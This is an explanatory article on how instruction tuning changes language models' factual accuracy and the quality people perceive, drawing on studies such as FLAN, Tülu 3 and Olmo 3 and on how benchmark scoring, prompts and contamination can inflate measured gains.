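# How instruction tuning affects the factual correctness of language models and the quality users perceive

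## Instruction tuning and the two things it may improve

Instruction tuning is the further training of a language model on written instructions paired with target responses. Developers apply it to a base model, which is trained only to predict the next piece of text, so that it follows requests. The tuned model may give more correct answers, and people may like its answers more. People call both changes improvement, and one release often brings both. But researchers check correctness against an answer key and ask people which answers they like, and either measure can improve without the other.

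### What a base model does with a question

A base model learns from a large amount of text, much of it from the web, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. This procedure does not specifically train the model to answer questions. On a web page, a question may be followed by an answer or, as on a worksheet, by another question.

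*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) gives examples of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, continuing a prompt instead of following it. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments. When shown some code and asked what a certain list in it was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options and stopped. Fortune (2022) described the same behavior with a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. Ouyang and colleagues chose their prompts to illustrate this behavior, and they noted that GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time.

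The base model could sometimes answer, but asking it directly was an unreliable way to get the answer. A simple remedy is to put a few worked examples in the prompt before the real question (few-shot prompting; zero-shot prompting uses none). Researchers still do this. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, a 2026 comparison of training stages, gives base models three examples each because they tend to be unstable when asked directly. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described tuning as a way to "unlock" capabilities that GPT-3 already had, because tuning took less than 2% of the compute and data of the original training. That comparison doesn't measure what the model knew, but the possibility of unlocking makes test scores harder to interpret. A tuned model that scores higher on facts may have more parametric knowledge (facts it can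 produce from its own weights), or it may just be better at producing the facts it already had.

The distinction between base and tuned models has also become less clear. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of fully open models whose developers deliberately included instruction data in base training to prepare for later tuning.

### From a quiz question to a training example

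Suppose a research dataset contains the question "Which planet has the shortest day?" and the answer "Jupiter". A template, a fixed wording with a slot in it, turns this row into an instruction.

| Piece | Text |
|---|---|
| Template | Answer this question about the solar system: {question} |
| Instruction | Answer this question about the solar system: Which planet has the shortest day? |
| Target response | Jupiter |

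To build FLAN, an early instruction-tuned model, Wei, Bosma and colleagues wrote ten templates for each of 62 datasets (*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, 2021). Up to three of the ten reversed the task. For a quiz question, a reversed template would give the model the answer, such as Jupiter, and ask it to write the question.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to reproduce the target response. The quantity that training reduces, the loss, is a sum of negative log probabilities over the tokens of the response:

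$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta\left(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the instruction, $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the response tokens, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns. The model reads the instruction, but the sum includes only its predictions of the response tokens. Suppose "Jupiter" is a single token, followed by a marker that ends the response. If the model gives "Jupiter" a probability of 0.2 and then the end marker 0.5, the loss is 1.61 + 0.69 = 2.30 (with natural logarithms), where the first term reflects how well the model predicts the astronomical answer and the second how well it predicts when to stop. Once training has raised the two probabilities to 0.9 and 0.95, the loss is 0.16.

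The formula has no term for truth, so if the dataset had listed Mercury as the answer, the same procedure would have pushed the model toward Mercury just as strongly. Every response token also has equal weight. In a response of several hundred tokens, the one that names the planet is a very small part of the sum, and the model learns phrasing, tone and layout from most of the others.

Leaving the instruction's tokens out of the loss is a convention, and perhaps not the best one. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, tuned five models on three datasets while varying the weight of instruction and response tokens. The convention did not give the best average score for any of the fifteen combinations of model and dataset, and the best weighting achieved an average relative gain of 6.55% over it. That figure probably overstates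 the advantage, because it compares one fixed setting with the best of 35 weightings, picked on the same benchmarks.

### Three kinds of tuning data

SFT will take any pairs of requests and responses, and developers have drawn them from three main places.

Task datasets are research datasets for tasks with checkable answers, such as question answering or classification, reworded as instructions in the way just shown, and their responses are short. Demonstrations are responses that people write for tuning, ideally to requests from real users. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors write them for InstructGPT, OpenAI's tuned version of GPT-3. Their SFT set had about 13,000 training prompts, some from customers and some that the contractors made up. Copied chatbot conversations use an existing chatbot's responses as the targets. The best-known early source is ShareGPT, a collection of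 chats that users chose to share. Such data is cheap and plentiful, and a model trained on it learns the source chatbot's mistakes as well as its style.

*How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) compared a dozen datasets of these and similar kinds. Responses in its ShareGPT data were on average more than eleven times as long as those in its sample of the FLAN collection. Going by the loss above, tuning on ShareGPT trains a model far more on writing like an assistant, for each fact it has to produce, than tuning on FLAN does.

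Developers now mix these kinds of data. The SFT data for Olmo 3's Instruct models contains about 2.15 million prompts. About 4% come from FLAN and 14% from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Ettinger and colleagues replaced responses from older models, such as GPT-3.5, with responses from GPT-4.1. A single training example can therefore combine a real user's request with a chatbot's answer.

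### Preference training and the "instruct" label

SFT only shows the model responses to copy, while preference training also shows it which responses are worse. In the version that Ouyang and colleagues used, raters (people paid to judge responses) rank between four and nine responses to the same request. A second model, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the responses that raters ranked higher. A reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the SFT model so that its responses earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It also avoids generating new responses during training, according to the engineers' overview *Large Language Models* (2026). Preferences can also come from sources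 other than people. Many of Olmo 3's pairs match a large model's response with a much smaller model's, and the large model's is presumed to be better. Whatever the source, this training rewards what the judge prefers, so it does not penalize a false statement that the judge misses.

Models that companies release as "instruct" versions have usually gone through both SFT and preference training, and often a further round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Comparing a base model with its instruct version therefore measures the combined effect of these stages and rarely isolates instruction tuning. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, give this caveat about their own comparison of base and instruct versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) makes the more general point that comparing public pairs of models cannot identify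 which part of the training caused a change, and that finding out takes experiments that start from one base model and vary the stages separately.

Olmo 3 reports scores after each stage of instruction tuning, which gives an idea of how much can be hidden when the stages are bundled together. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 16.5% after SFT, 20.7% after DPO and 14.1% after the final reinforcement learning. On AlpacaEval 2, where a model judges the quality of chat responses, the scores after the same stages were 21.8, 43.3 and 40.9. Anyone who tested only the finished model and attributed its results to SFT would almost double SFT's chat score and miss the rise and fall in recall.

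Some developers release the intermediate versions. *Coopshift* (2026) lists seven model families with separate base, SFT and preference- or reward-trained releases. Comparing these releases still requires checking how each was trained. Ettinger and colleagues began the SFT of Olmo 3 Instruct from a sibling model that had already gone through SFT on step-by-step reasoning, so two rounds of tuning separate "base" from "Instruct SFT".

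### Correct, accurate and liked

Factual correctness means that what a model states about the world is true, regardless of who judges it. Benchmark accuracy, the share of a fixed test's questions that the model answers correctly under the test's scoring rule, is an imperfect measure of factual correctness. For example, MMLU, a widely used test with about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, records only which option the model picked. A model gets no credit for a correct answer in a form the scoring program cannot read, and a model that guesses at random among the four options scores about 25%.

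Perceived quality is how good people judge a response to be. Researchers often express it as a win rate, the share of paired comparisons in which raters prefer one model's response to another's. A win rate depends on the opponent and does not show how much better the preferred responses were. Ouyang and colleagues also had raters score each response from 1 to 7 for overall quality and tick separate boxes for particular faults. One box was for hallucination, which in that study meant making up information that was absent from a text the model was supposed to work from. A rater could tick that box and still give the response a 6. Raters in the study agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

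Models with similar accuracy can have very different win rates. When Wang and colleagues tuned the same 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on different datasets, its MMLU score rose from 42.3% to 50.6% with FLAN data and to 49.3% with ShareGPT data. Against a fixed older OpenAI model, the FLAN-tuned version had a win rate of 3.2% and the ShareGPT-tuned version 70.5%. GPT-4 judged the responses in place of people, and Wang and colleagues found that its verdicts correlated with how many different tokens a model produced, so much of the gap may be due to length.

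### Raters, users and results

Imagine that a teacher writing a quiz asks two models which planet has the shortest day. The first answer is "Jupiter." The second is a friendly paragraph that names Mercury, because it is closest to the Sun, moves fastest, and completes an orbit in just 88 days. The first answer is correct, since Jupiter turns once in just under ten hours. Mercury does orbit the Sun in 88 days, but that is the length of its year, and its day is far longer than Earth's.

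An answer key settles this, but a rater might well prefer the paragraph, which gives a reason and contains a true, checkable number. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), crowdworkers were less likely to notice factual errors in more assertive answers. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators sometimes rewarded fluency, length and apparent completeness, features that allowed errors to go unnoticed.

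Raters may also misjudge what would satisfy a user. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their raters had not written the requests, could misread what a user had wanted, and did not know where a response would be used. According to the *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026), a user's satisfaction depends partly on their expectations and earlier interactions, which an outsider does not know. Satisfaction is therefore hard for others to guess. For *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), pairs of annotators read the same two dialogues and chose which system the user would find more satisfying, or "about the same". They agreed 47.4% of the time, which was not far above chance according to a statistic that corrects for chance agreement.

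Users' satisfaction may also change once they see the result of using an answer. The teacher may be satisfied with "Mercury" until a pupil objects. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate a computer for someone, collects one satisfaction rating when the agent delivers its work and, for tasks that change something on a website, another after a check of what changed. Its "user" is a model playing a person and given that person's full need. Its ratings separated successful work from failed work better than outside ratings did. This fits the idea that outsiders miss something, though a simulated user is weak evidence about real ones.

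A study can thus report higher accuracy, better ratings or more satisfied users without showing that anyone who used the model got correct answers. When instruction tuning raises a model's benchmark accuracy, do its users get more correct answers, and do they think better of the model for that reason?

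## Accuracy gains on tasks the model was not trained on

A model tuned on quiz questions may get better at other quiz questions through practice. To find out whether instruction tuning has broader benefits, researchers have to test the model on kinds of tasks that weren't in its tuning data. FLAN, which Google researchers introduced in 2021, was an early and influential attempt to do this.

### How FLAN withheld whole kinds of task

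Wei and colleagues grouped their 62 datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis (judging whether a review is positive), and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). To test a cluster, they tuned a fresh copy of the base model on the other clusters, leaving out any that were too similar to the one being tested. For example, the model tested on inference was not tuned on paraphrase detection either. "FLAN" therefore refers to several models, each tuned on a different set of clusters.

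The base model, LaMDA-PT, had 137 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Wei and colleagues took at most 30,000 examples from each dataset and put each example into one of that dataset's ten templates, chosen at random. For tasks with a fixed set of answers, the prompt listed the options. Tuning took about 60 hours and added less than 2% to the number of training steps.

FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given worked examples. For that count, Wei and colleagues used the prompt template that had scored best on separate development data. The choice of template can matter a lot. On CB, an inference test with only 56 validation examples, FLAN averaged 64.1% across templates and scored 83.9% with the selected one. The GPT-3 researchers had optimized their prompts too, but someone typing a single request has no development data for choosing a template. Because GPT-3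 is a different and larger base model, comparing FLAN with untuned LaMDA-PT better shows what tuning did.

### Variety of tasks, and the instructions themselves

In one experiment, Wei and colleagues withheld three task clusters and added seven others to the tuning data one at a time. Each addition except sentiment analysis raised the average score on the withheld tasks, and the score had not leveled off by the seventh. Using up to four datasets per cluster instead of one improved the average by almost 10%. Using more templates per dataset made almost no difference, which surprised the researchers, who had written ten per dataset to keep the model from relying on particular wordings.

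They also tested whether the instructions were necessary, since practice on many tasks might have been enough. They tuned one version on bare inputs and outputs. A translation example, for instance, was just an English sentence followed by a French one. Across four withheld task clusters, this version averaged 37.3, compared with 55.2 for FLAN. The untuned model's published scores on the same datasets average about 38.5, so tuning without instructions produced no overall gain.

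That test put the version tuned without instructions at a disadvantage, because it had to follow instructions during testing. In a fairer variant, each example included the name of its task and dataset in both tuning and testing. This version averaged 47.0, and its gain over the base model was about half of FLAN's. On these tests, practice on labeled tasks seems to account for roughly half of the improvement and natural-language instructions for the rest.

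### Where tuning did not help

FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tests of commonsense reasoning and coreference resolution (working out what a pronoun refers to). Its score fell from 57.0% to 56.4% on HellaSwag, where the model picks the best continuation of a passage, and from 68.3% to 67.3% on Winogrande, a pronoun test.

Wei and colleagues explain this by the form of the tests, which present an unfinished sentence or paragraph. The base model was already trained to continue text, so an instruction to do so adds little. By contrast, when they asked it to translate "The dog runs" into French, it continued with "The dog runs after the cat". The explanation doesn't fit the results on StoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a short story. Tuning raised accuracy there from 79.5% to 92.2%.

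The pattern fits the idea that instruction tuning lets the model use abilities it already had, mostly by helping it recognize which task a prompt describes.

### Stored facts and supplied passages

FLAN's question-answering results come from two kinds of test. In reading comprehension, the model can find the answer in a passage included in the prompt. Closed-book questions come without a passage, so only they measure the facts stored in the model's parameters. The table gives zero-shot scores, with FLAN's averaged over prompt templates.

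| Test | Passage supplied? | Base model | FLAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | No | 18.4 | 55.0 |
| Natural Questions | No | 3.2 | 18.6 |
| ARC Challenge | No | 42.0 | 61.7 |
| ARC Easy | No | 76.4 | 79.5 |
| MultiRC | Yes | 60.0 | 74.5 |
| DROP | Yes | 3.8 | 21.9 |
| BoolQ | Yes | 81.0 | 80.2 |

(MultiRC and DROP use a score that gives partial credit; the others show the percentage correct.)

FLAN's zero-shot accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, was triple that of the untuned model. The tuning data for this test contained no closed-book question answering, so FLAN is unlikely to have learned many of the answers from it. Stronger evidence for this is that the untuned model scored 55.1% with ten worked examples in its prompt, and zero-shot FLAN only matched that score. With examples, FLAN reached 57.2%, about two points above the untuned model under similar conditions.

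Most of the apparent gain in knowledge on TriviaQA was therefore available without changing the model's weights. Instruction tuning still helps people who ask a question without first giving ten example questions, but the gain is in access to facts rather than knowledge of them. The low zero-shot baseline also exaggerates this gain slightly, because Wei and colleagues gave the base model prompts designed for GPT-3 without adapting them.

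FLAN's score on Natural Questions, a test made up of real search queries, rose from 18.6% to 27.2% when the prompt included examples. Wei and colleagues suggest that examples help the model understand what form of answer the test expects, so some of the answers marked wrong without examples were probably correct facts in the wrong form.

### More tasks and different data

T0 appeared at about the same time as FLAN. Other researchers had made it by tuning an 11-billion-parameter model from Google's T5 family on prompted task datasets, and it too improved on tasks outside its tuning data. A larger collection of tasks soon showed that these gains did not always carry over to instructions in another style.

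Super-NaturalInstructions is a collection of 1,616 tasks of 76 types, contributed by 88 people. In *Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models*, Wang (2025) describes how the project tuned T5 models on some task types and tested them on others. Each prompt contained a full definition of the task and, by default, two worked examples. On 119 English test tasks, the tuned 11-billion-parameter model, Tk-Instruct, scored 62.0, compared with 30.2 for untuned T5, 32.3 for T0 and 45.0 for GPT-3. Wang suspects that the prompts in T0's tuning data were too different from the longer definitions in this test.

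These scores measure how much a response overlaps with a reference answer, which is not quite the same as accuracy. Repeating the answer from one of the worked examples scored 28.5, so the untuned model was barely doing the tasks. On grammar correction, copying the faulty sentence unchanged scored 87 and Tk-Instruct scored 88. The test tasks are also a weak test of factual correctness, since most of them, such as writing a title or tagging keywords, use a text given in the prompt.

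The experiments support FLAN's finding about task variety. Increasing the number of tuning tasks from six to the full 757 raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score from 43.7 to 54.3, with no sign of a plateau, but adding more examples of each task soon stopped helping.

Accuracy gains also depend on the kind of tuning data. *INSTRUCTEVAL* (Chia, Hong and colleagues, 2023) compared open models with their base models on five tests covering knowledge, reasoning, reading and code. Flan-T5, a T5 model tuned on an expanded FLAN collection of 1,836 tasks, gained 29.5 points on average at 11 billion parameters. OPT-IML, also tuned on task datasets, gained 16.5. Vicuna, tuned on shared ChatGPT conversations, gained 1.0 at 13 billion parameters, and Dolly V2, tuned on 15,000 human-written examples, lost 0.7.

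This comparison favors Flan-T5 in two ways. Untuned T5 scored about 25% on MMLU, no better than guessing, while Vicuna's base model already scored about 46% and had less room to improve. One of Flan-T5's largest gains, 49.7 points, was also on DROP, which is among FLAN's original datasets, so its training may well have included that task. After tuning, Flan-T5 still scored higher than Vicuna on MMLU, 54.5% to 49.7%.

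In the same study, Chia and colleagues had ChatGPT grade responses to 200 writing prompts on a scale of 1 to 5, and the grades did not follow the accuracy results. Dolly V2, whose accuracy had fallen, averaged 3.30 for relevance. Flan-T5 averaged 2.58, the lowest of the five models graded.

### Does tuning still harm small models?

In the FLAN experiments, Wei and colleagues tuned models of 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. The two largest improved on withheld tasks, while the other three got worse. They suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks might use up a small model's capacity and leave too little for following new instructions.

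Later results count against this as a general rule:

- **Tk-Instruct.** The smallest of five tuned T5 models scored 40.1 on Super-NaturalInstructions, well above the 30.2 of the untuned 11-billion-parameter model. Its tuning data covered far more than 40 tasks, so if capacity were the problem, the harm should have been greater.
- **Flan-T5.** At 3 billion parameters, tuning raised MMLU accuracy from about 23% to 49.2%.
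- **Chat-tuned models.** T5 has a different architecture from LaMDA-PT, which might explain the difference. But two 7-billion-parameter models that, like LaMDA-PT, simply predict the next token also gained more than three points on average in Chia and colleagues' tests. They learned from chatbot-written data, not task datasets, and one of them lost 7.4 points on DROP.

None of these studies repeats FLAN's experiment with a modern small model, so they can't show what went wrong in 2021. But they show that a model with fewer than 8 billion parameters can improve on unfamiliar tasks after tuning. Dolly V2, a larger model, got slightly worse, and Chia and colleagues attribute such differences mostly to the data.

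Very small models may face another limit. *It's All Training* (2026) describes two models with 600 million parameters, one trained on Wikipedia and the other on educational documents. Before tuning, neither produced valid answers to multiple-choice questions. The researchers then tuned both on about 100,000 conversations and nearly 40,000 practice questions from MMLU's own auxiliary training set. Both scored at chance on the MMLU test, with 24.0% and 25.6%. Tuning could teach them the answer format but not the knowledge to choose correctly. A model of the same size whose original training data included instructions and answer formats scored 16 to 17 points higher across the multiple-choice tests.

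### Task data in current recipes

Developers of open models still use FLAN data, mixed with many other kinds of data. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) published a full recipe for tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 base models in *Tülu 3*. Its SFT data contains 939,344 prompts, of which 89,982, just under 10%, come from the expanded FLAN collection. They chose FLAN for its diversity and categorized it as "knowledge recall". More than a third of all the prompts are for math, and others cover code, safety, chat and many languages.

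Lambert and colleagues removed some parts of the training data, one at a time, and retuned the 8-billion-parameter model each time to see what those parts contributed. In the table, GSM8K tests grade-school math, and the persona data is a set of synthetic math, coding and instruction-following prompts.

| SFT data | PopQA | MMLU | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mix | 29.3 | 62.1 | 76.2 | 12.4 |
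| Without math | 29.5 | 62.2 | 64.1 | 12.0 |
| Without WildChat | 28.9 | 61.0 | 75.8 | 7.5 |
| Without safety data | 29.5 | 62.0 | 76.9 | 12.4 |
| Without persona data | 29.4 | 62.4 | 76.8 | 13.5 |

Removing the math data lowered the math score by 12 points, and removing WildChat's real conversations cut the chat score by more than a third. Factual recall on PopQA barely changed in any of the runs. No run removes FLAN alone, so we can't tell from these experiments whether the data labeled "knowledge recall" improves recall. The choice of data can affect recall somewhat, since a model of this size trained on the same group's previous SFT mix, Tülu 2, scored only 23.3% on PopQA. But the two mixes differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to any one dataset.

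As Lambert and colleagues increased the amount of SFT data, the average score rose, but the score on TruthfulQA fell. TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

"Unseen" also means something different for these recipes than it does for FLAN. FLAN's developers withheld entire types of task from training, whereas Tülu 3's developers picked skills they wanted to improve, collected data for those skills, and removed training prompts that overlapped with test questions. They did not look at a second set of benchmarks until development was over, but these cover mostly the same skills. A high math score for Tülu 3 therefore shows that it can solve new math problems after training on math. It is weaker evidence than FLAN's results that tuning on some tasks improves performance on others.

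Other projects have adopted the Tülu 3 mix. *Puro-2B* (2026) uses its English portion to tune a small model, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes how the developers of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, reused and later corrected it. To reduce the number of wrong answers OLMo 2 learned, they took the synthetic math questions in two of the subsets, had a model answer each one five times, and kept only those on which a majority of the answers agreed. They also dropped prompts that mentioned a date cutoff, because models tuned on them had begun to invent cutoff dates for their own knowledge.

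The mixes keep growing, and short-answer tasks make up less of them. FLAN's share fell to about 4% in Olmo 3's Instruct data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows most of the same procedure, lists some 228,000 examples of tool use and 186,000 of Python programming in that data. Olmo 3's Think models, which reason at length before answering, were trained during SFT to reproduce about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two other models, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports an SFT mix of 9.01 million examples and calls the model's strengths "uneven" before reinforcement learning.

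Further training on good responses can lower the accuracy of a model that is already well tuned. Ettinger and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter Think model that had finished SFT and trained it further on responses from Qwen3 32B, a larger model that outscored it on every test they reported. The Think model's average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5, and its MMLU score fell from 76.1% to 72.6%. They suspect that the new responses were weaker than those the model had already learned from. When they instead used preference training, pairing each of the same responses with a worse one from a much smaller model, the average rose from 70.3 to 72.9. Most of that gain came from math, code and reasoning, and MMLU fell slightly, to 75.5%.

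Tülu 3's training ends with reinforcement learning on math and precise instructions, where the model receives a reward only if a program confirms its answer. The 8-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score rose from 76.2% after supervised fine-tuning to 84.3% after preference training and 87.6% after reinforcement learning. Its PopQA scores at the same three stages were 29.3%, 29.3% and 29.1%.

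## How accuracy gains are measured, and what can inflate them

Instruction tuning can raise a benchmark score without adding knowledge, because a benchmark gives credit only for answers that its scoring program can read. Suppose a model can correctly answer 70% of a test's questions, but before tuning only 60% of those answers are in a form the program can read. Its measured accuracy is 0.70 × 0.60 = 42%. If tuning raises the readable share to 95% with no change in the 70%, measured accuracy rises by 24.5 points to 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5%.

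Accuracy can rise even when tuning reduces what the model knows. In the same example, if tuning had also cut the share of known answers from 70% to 65%, accuracy would still have risen to about 62%.

For a real model, researchers have to estimate a figure like the 70% from tests, and the estimate depends on how they ask the questions. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) followed facts through a model's original training, checking whether a fact that the model could retrieve in some formats also became retrievable in another by the expected point. This happened for 72.3% of facts with multiple-choice questions, 49.7% with open questions and 31.9% with sentence completion. So knowing an answer and stating it are harder to separate in practice than in the example.

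### Reading an answer from probabilities or from text

Researchers can score a multiple-choice question by showing the model the question and its lettered options, then comparing the probabilities it assigns to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token. The most probable letter counts as the answer. In a variant called cloze scoring, the prompt contains only the question, and researchers compare the probabilities of the full answers. Both methods suit base models because they yield an answer even when the model would have written something else.

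Wei and colleagues noted a weakness of comparing the probabilities a model assigns to answer words. The model may spread its probability over many ways of saying yes, which leaves little for the word "yes" itself. FLAN's prompts therefore listed the permitted answers.

The alternative is to let the model write a response and extract its choice from the text. For tuned models, the two methods can often record different answers. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, scored four tuned models on MMLU both ways. The last column shows how often the answers differed.

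| Model | Score from first token | Score from text | Answers that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 30.2 | 50.8 | 56.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.9 | 43.1 | 51.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40.2 | 47.6 | 35.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.2 | 53.6 | 10.2% |

The prompt asked for a single letter, but Gemma usually began with the word "Answer:", and the Llama models began with a space. Reading the second or third token instead helped only slightly. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a companion study by much the same group, describes other causes, such as refusals and openings like "Sure". Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, but first-token scoring still recorded a letter for each.

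These models are old, and the mismatch was already small for Mistral and the largest Llama 2. But the results show how first-token scoring can understate the effect of tuning. If tuning teaches a model to open with a friendly phrase, its score may fall even though its answers are just as good.

Measured accuracy also depends on how the scoring program finds the answer in a response. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) applied three extraction rules to the same saved responses from Qwen3 8B to GSM8K's math questions. Accuracy was 90.37% when the rule took the last number in the response, 87.87% when it required a number after a particular marker, and 54.59% under a looser rule based on phrases and equals signs.

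The limit on response length matters even more. In Verma's tests, the same model scored 0.08% when allowed 8 tokens per answer and 93.18% when allowed 1,024. At 256 tokens it scored 51.55%, which might seem plausible, but the limit had cut off 59.2% of the responses.

Such choices can bias a comparison between a base model and its tuned version. Base models typically keep writing until they reach the length limit, so a rule that takes the last number in the output may pick up one written after the answer. A tuned model that stops after answering avoids this problem.

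### Choosing an answer and ranking statements

If much of a gain comes from the model getting better at answering questions, a measure that doesn't require it to answer should change less. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, tested this idea on 95 open models and 88,910 multiple-choice questions from ten datasets. They used another model to turn each answer option into a statement. For a question about which planet has the shortest day, the statements would include "Jupiter is the planet with the shortest day" and "Mercury is the planet with the shortest day". The researchers then recorded which statement the tested model assigned the highest probability per token, and separately asked it the original question.

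Tuned models did much better than base models when prompted for an answer, in that prompting became more accurate than statement ranking at a smaller model size. Tuning made little difference to how models ranked statements. Bondielli and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning mainly improves how models turn the probabilities learned in their original training into answers, and does not substantially change those probabilities.

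The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker. The most probable statement was usually barely more probable than the next, so small differences in wording could decide the ranking. Large models also answered far more questions correctly when asked than their statement rankings would suggest, so the ranking misses much of what they can do and could also miss a change in knowledge. Bondielli and colleagues caution that the ranking is not a direct measure of knowledge.

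### The baseline and the prompt

In the invented example, the base model had to answer without worked examples. Suppose a few examples in the prompt raise its rate of scorable answers from 60% to 90%. Its accuracy would then be 63%, and the gain from tuning would shrink from 24.5 points to 3.5. Similarly, on TriviaQA, the untuned model matched FLAN, the tuned version, when given ten examples.

The right baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. People rarely put worked examples before a question, so a comparison without examples is closer to what they would notice. To measure what tuning adds to a model's knowledge, researchers need to prompt the base model in a way that draws out the facts it has already learned. For this reason, *ListQA* (2026), a test in which models list facts, includes worked examples in the prompts for base models (few-shot) but not in those for tuned models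 (zero-shot).

All three tuned models still scored substantially higher than their base models on *ListQA*, where a model graded the lists for correctness and completeness. The base models already followed the list format moderately well, and tuning improved their formatting only marginally, so it is hard to attribute the whole gain to format. But results on factual recall are mixed. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026), a base model given sentences to complete outperformed its tuned version in chat.

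Results on reasoning tests also depend on the baseline. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that worked examples raised the accuracy of the Gemma 2 9B base model by 20 to 54 points, depending on the source of the questions, and closed much of the gap to its tuned version. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), the tuned Llama 3 70B beat its base model on GSM8K when both had worked examples, but did 32.7% worse than the base model without them. In the test without examples, however, the base model used a decoding method that draws out step-by-step reasoning, while the researchers sampled the tuned model repeatedly. The reversal may be due as much to that difference as to tuning.

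Small changes to the prompt can move scores as well:

- **Order of options.** In *Look at the Text*, Wang and colleagues introduced typos, swapped words and shuffled the options. Shuffling made answers less consistent than any other change, whether they read the answer from the first token or from the text. For three of the four models, the text answers were clearly the steadier of the two.
- **Labels.** *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) compared tuned models on the same MMLU questions with different option labels. Average accuracy was 42.16% with letters and 32.62% with Roman numerals, and ordinary numbers did best.
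- **Sample answers.** For *My Answer is C*, Wang and colleagues showed Llama 2 70B a dummy question with "Answer: C" to demonstrate the format. On a set of opinion questions, C then had the highest first-token probability about 85% of the time. It had been 32.1% when the prompt just told the model to start with a letter.

A score from the best of several prompts, as with FLAN's selected templates, overstates how well the model would do on a typical request. If only the tuned model is scored this way, the reported gain is too large.

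### Leaked questions

A model may also have been trained on the test questions. Benchmark questions posted on the web can end up in the original training data, and tuning datasets sometimes include them directly. When the maintainers of a popular leaderboard for open models revised it in 2024, they wrote that some instruction-tuning sets had included GSM8K and TruthfulQA.

Outsiders can seldom check whether a model's training data overlaps with the test data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 30 models and found usable information about this overlap for only nine. Developers had released the training data for four of them and published their methods and statistics for the other five.

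Checks for overlap between training and test data need to catch paraphrased questions as well as identical ones, since both give away the answer. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, checking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning.

### Practice on the test's format

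Training on questions similar to those in a test can prepare a model for it, even if the developer has removed every test question from the training data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". They argue that it makes models' scores hard to compare because some models get more of it than others, but they don't consider it cheating.

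They tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They divided the models at November 2023, around when developers began to report practices such as putting instruction data into the original training, and fitted this equation to the scores:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the computing power used in the original training, $r$ is the score from random guessing, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Accuracy stays at $r$ until $\log C$ passes a threshold $c_e$, then rises at a rate $\alpha$. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so its coefficient $\theta$ is the average advantage of newer models over older ones trained with the same computing power. This advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

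Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model on the same practice examples before testing it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 math examples for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, whose advantage nearly disappeared on both tests.

So much practice might teach real skills, especially in math, and so erase real differences between models. Another experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues avoids this problem because it involves no further training. They rescored MMLU with the cloze method, so that models no longer had to choose among lettered options, and the newer models' advantage disappeared. On ARC and HellaSwag, which researchers usually score by the cloze method, newer models had no advantage until the team rewrote the questions in MMLU's format. The newer models were better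 at multiple-choice questions, but there was no sign that they knew more.

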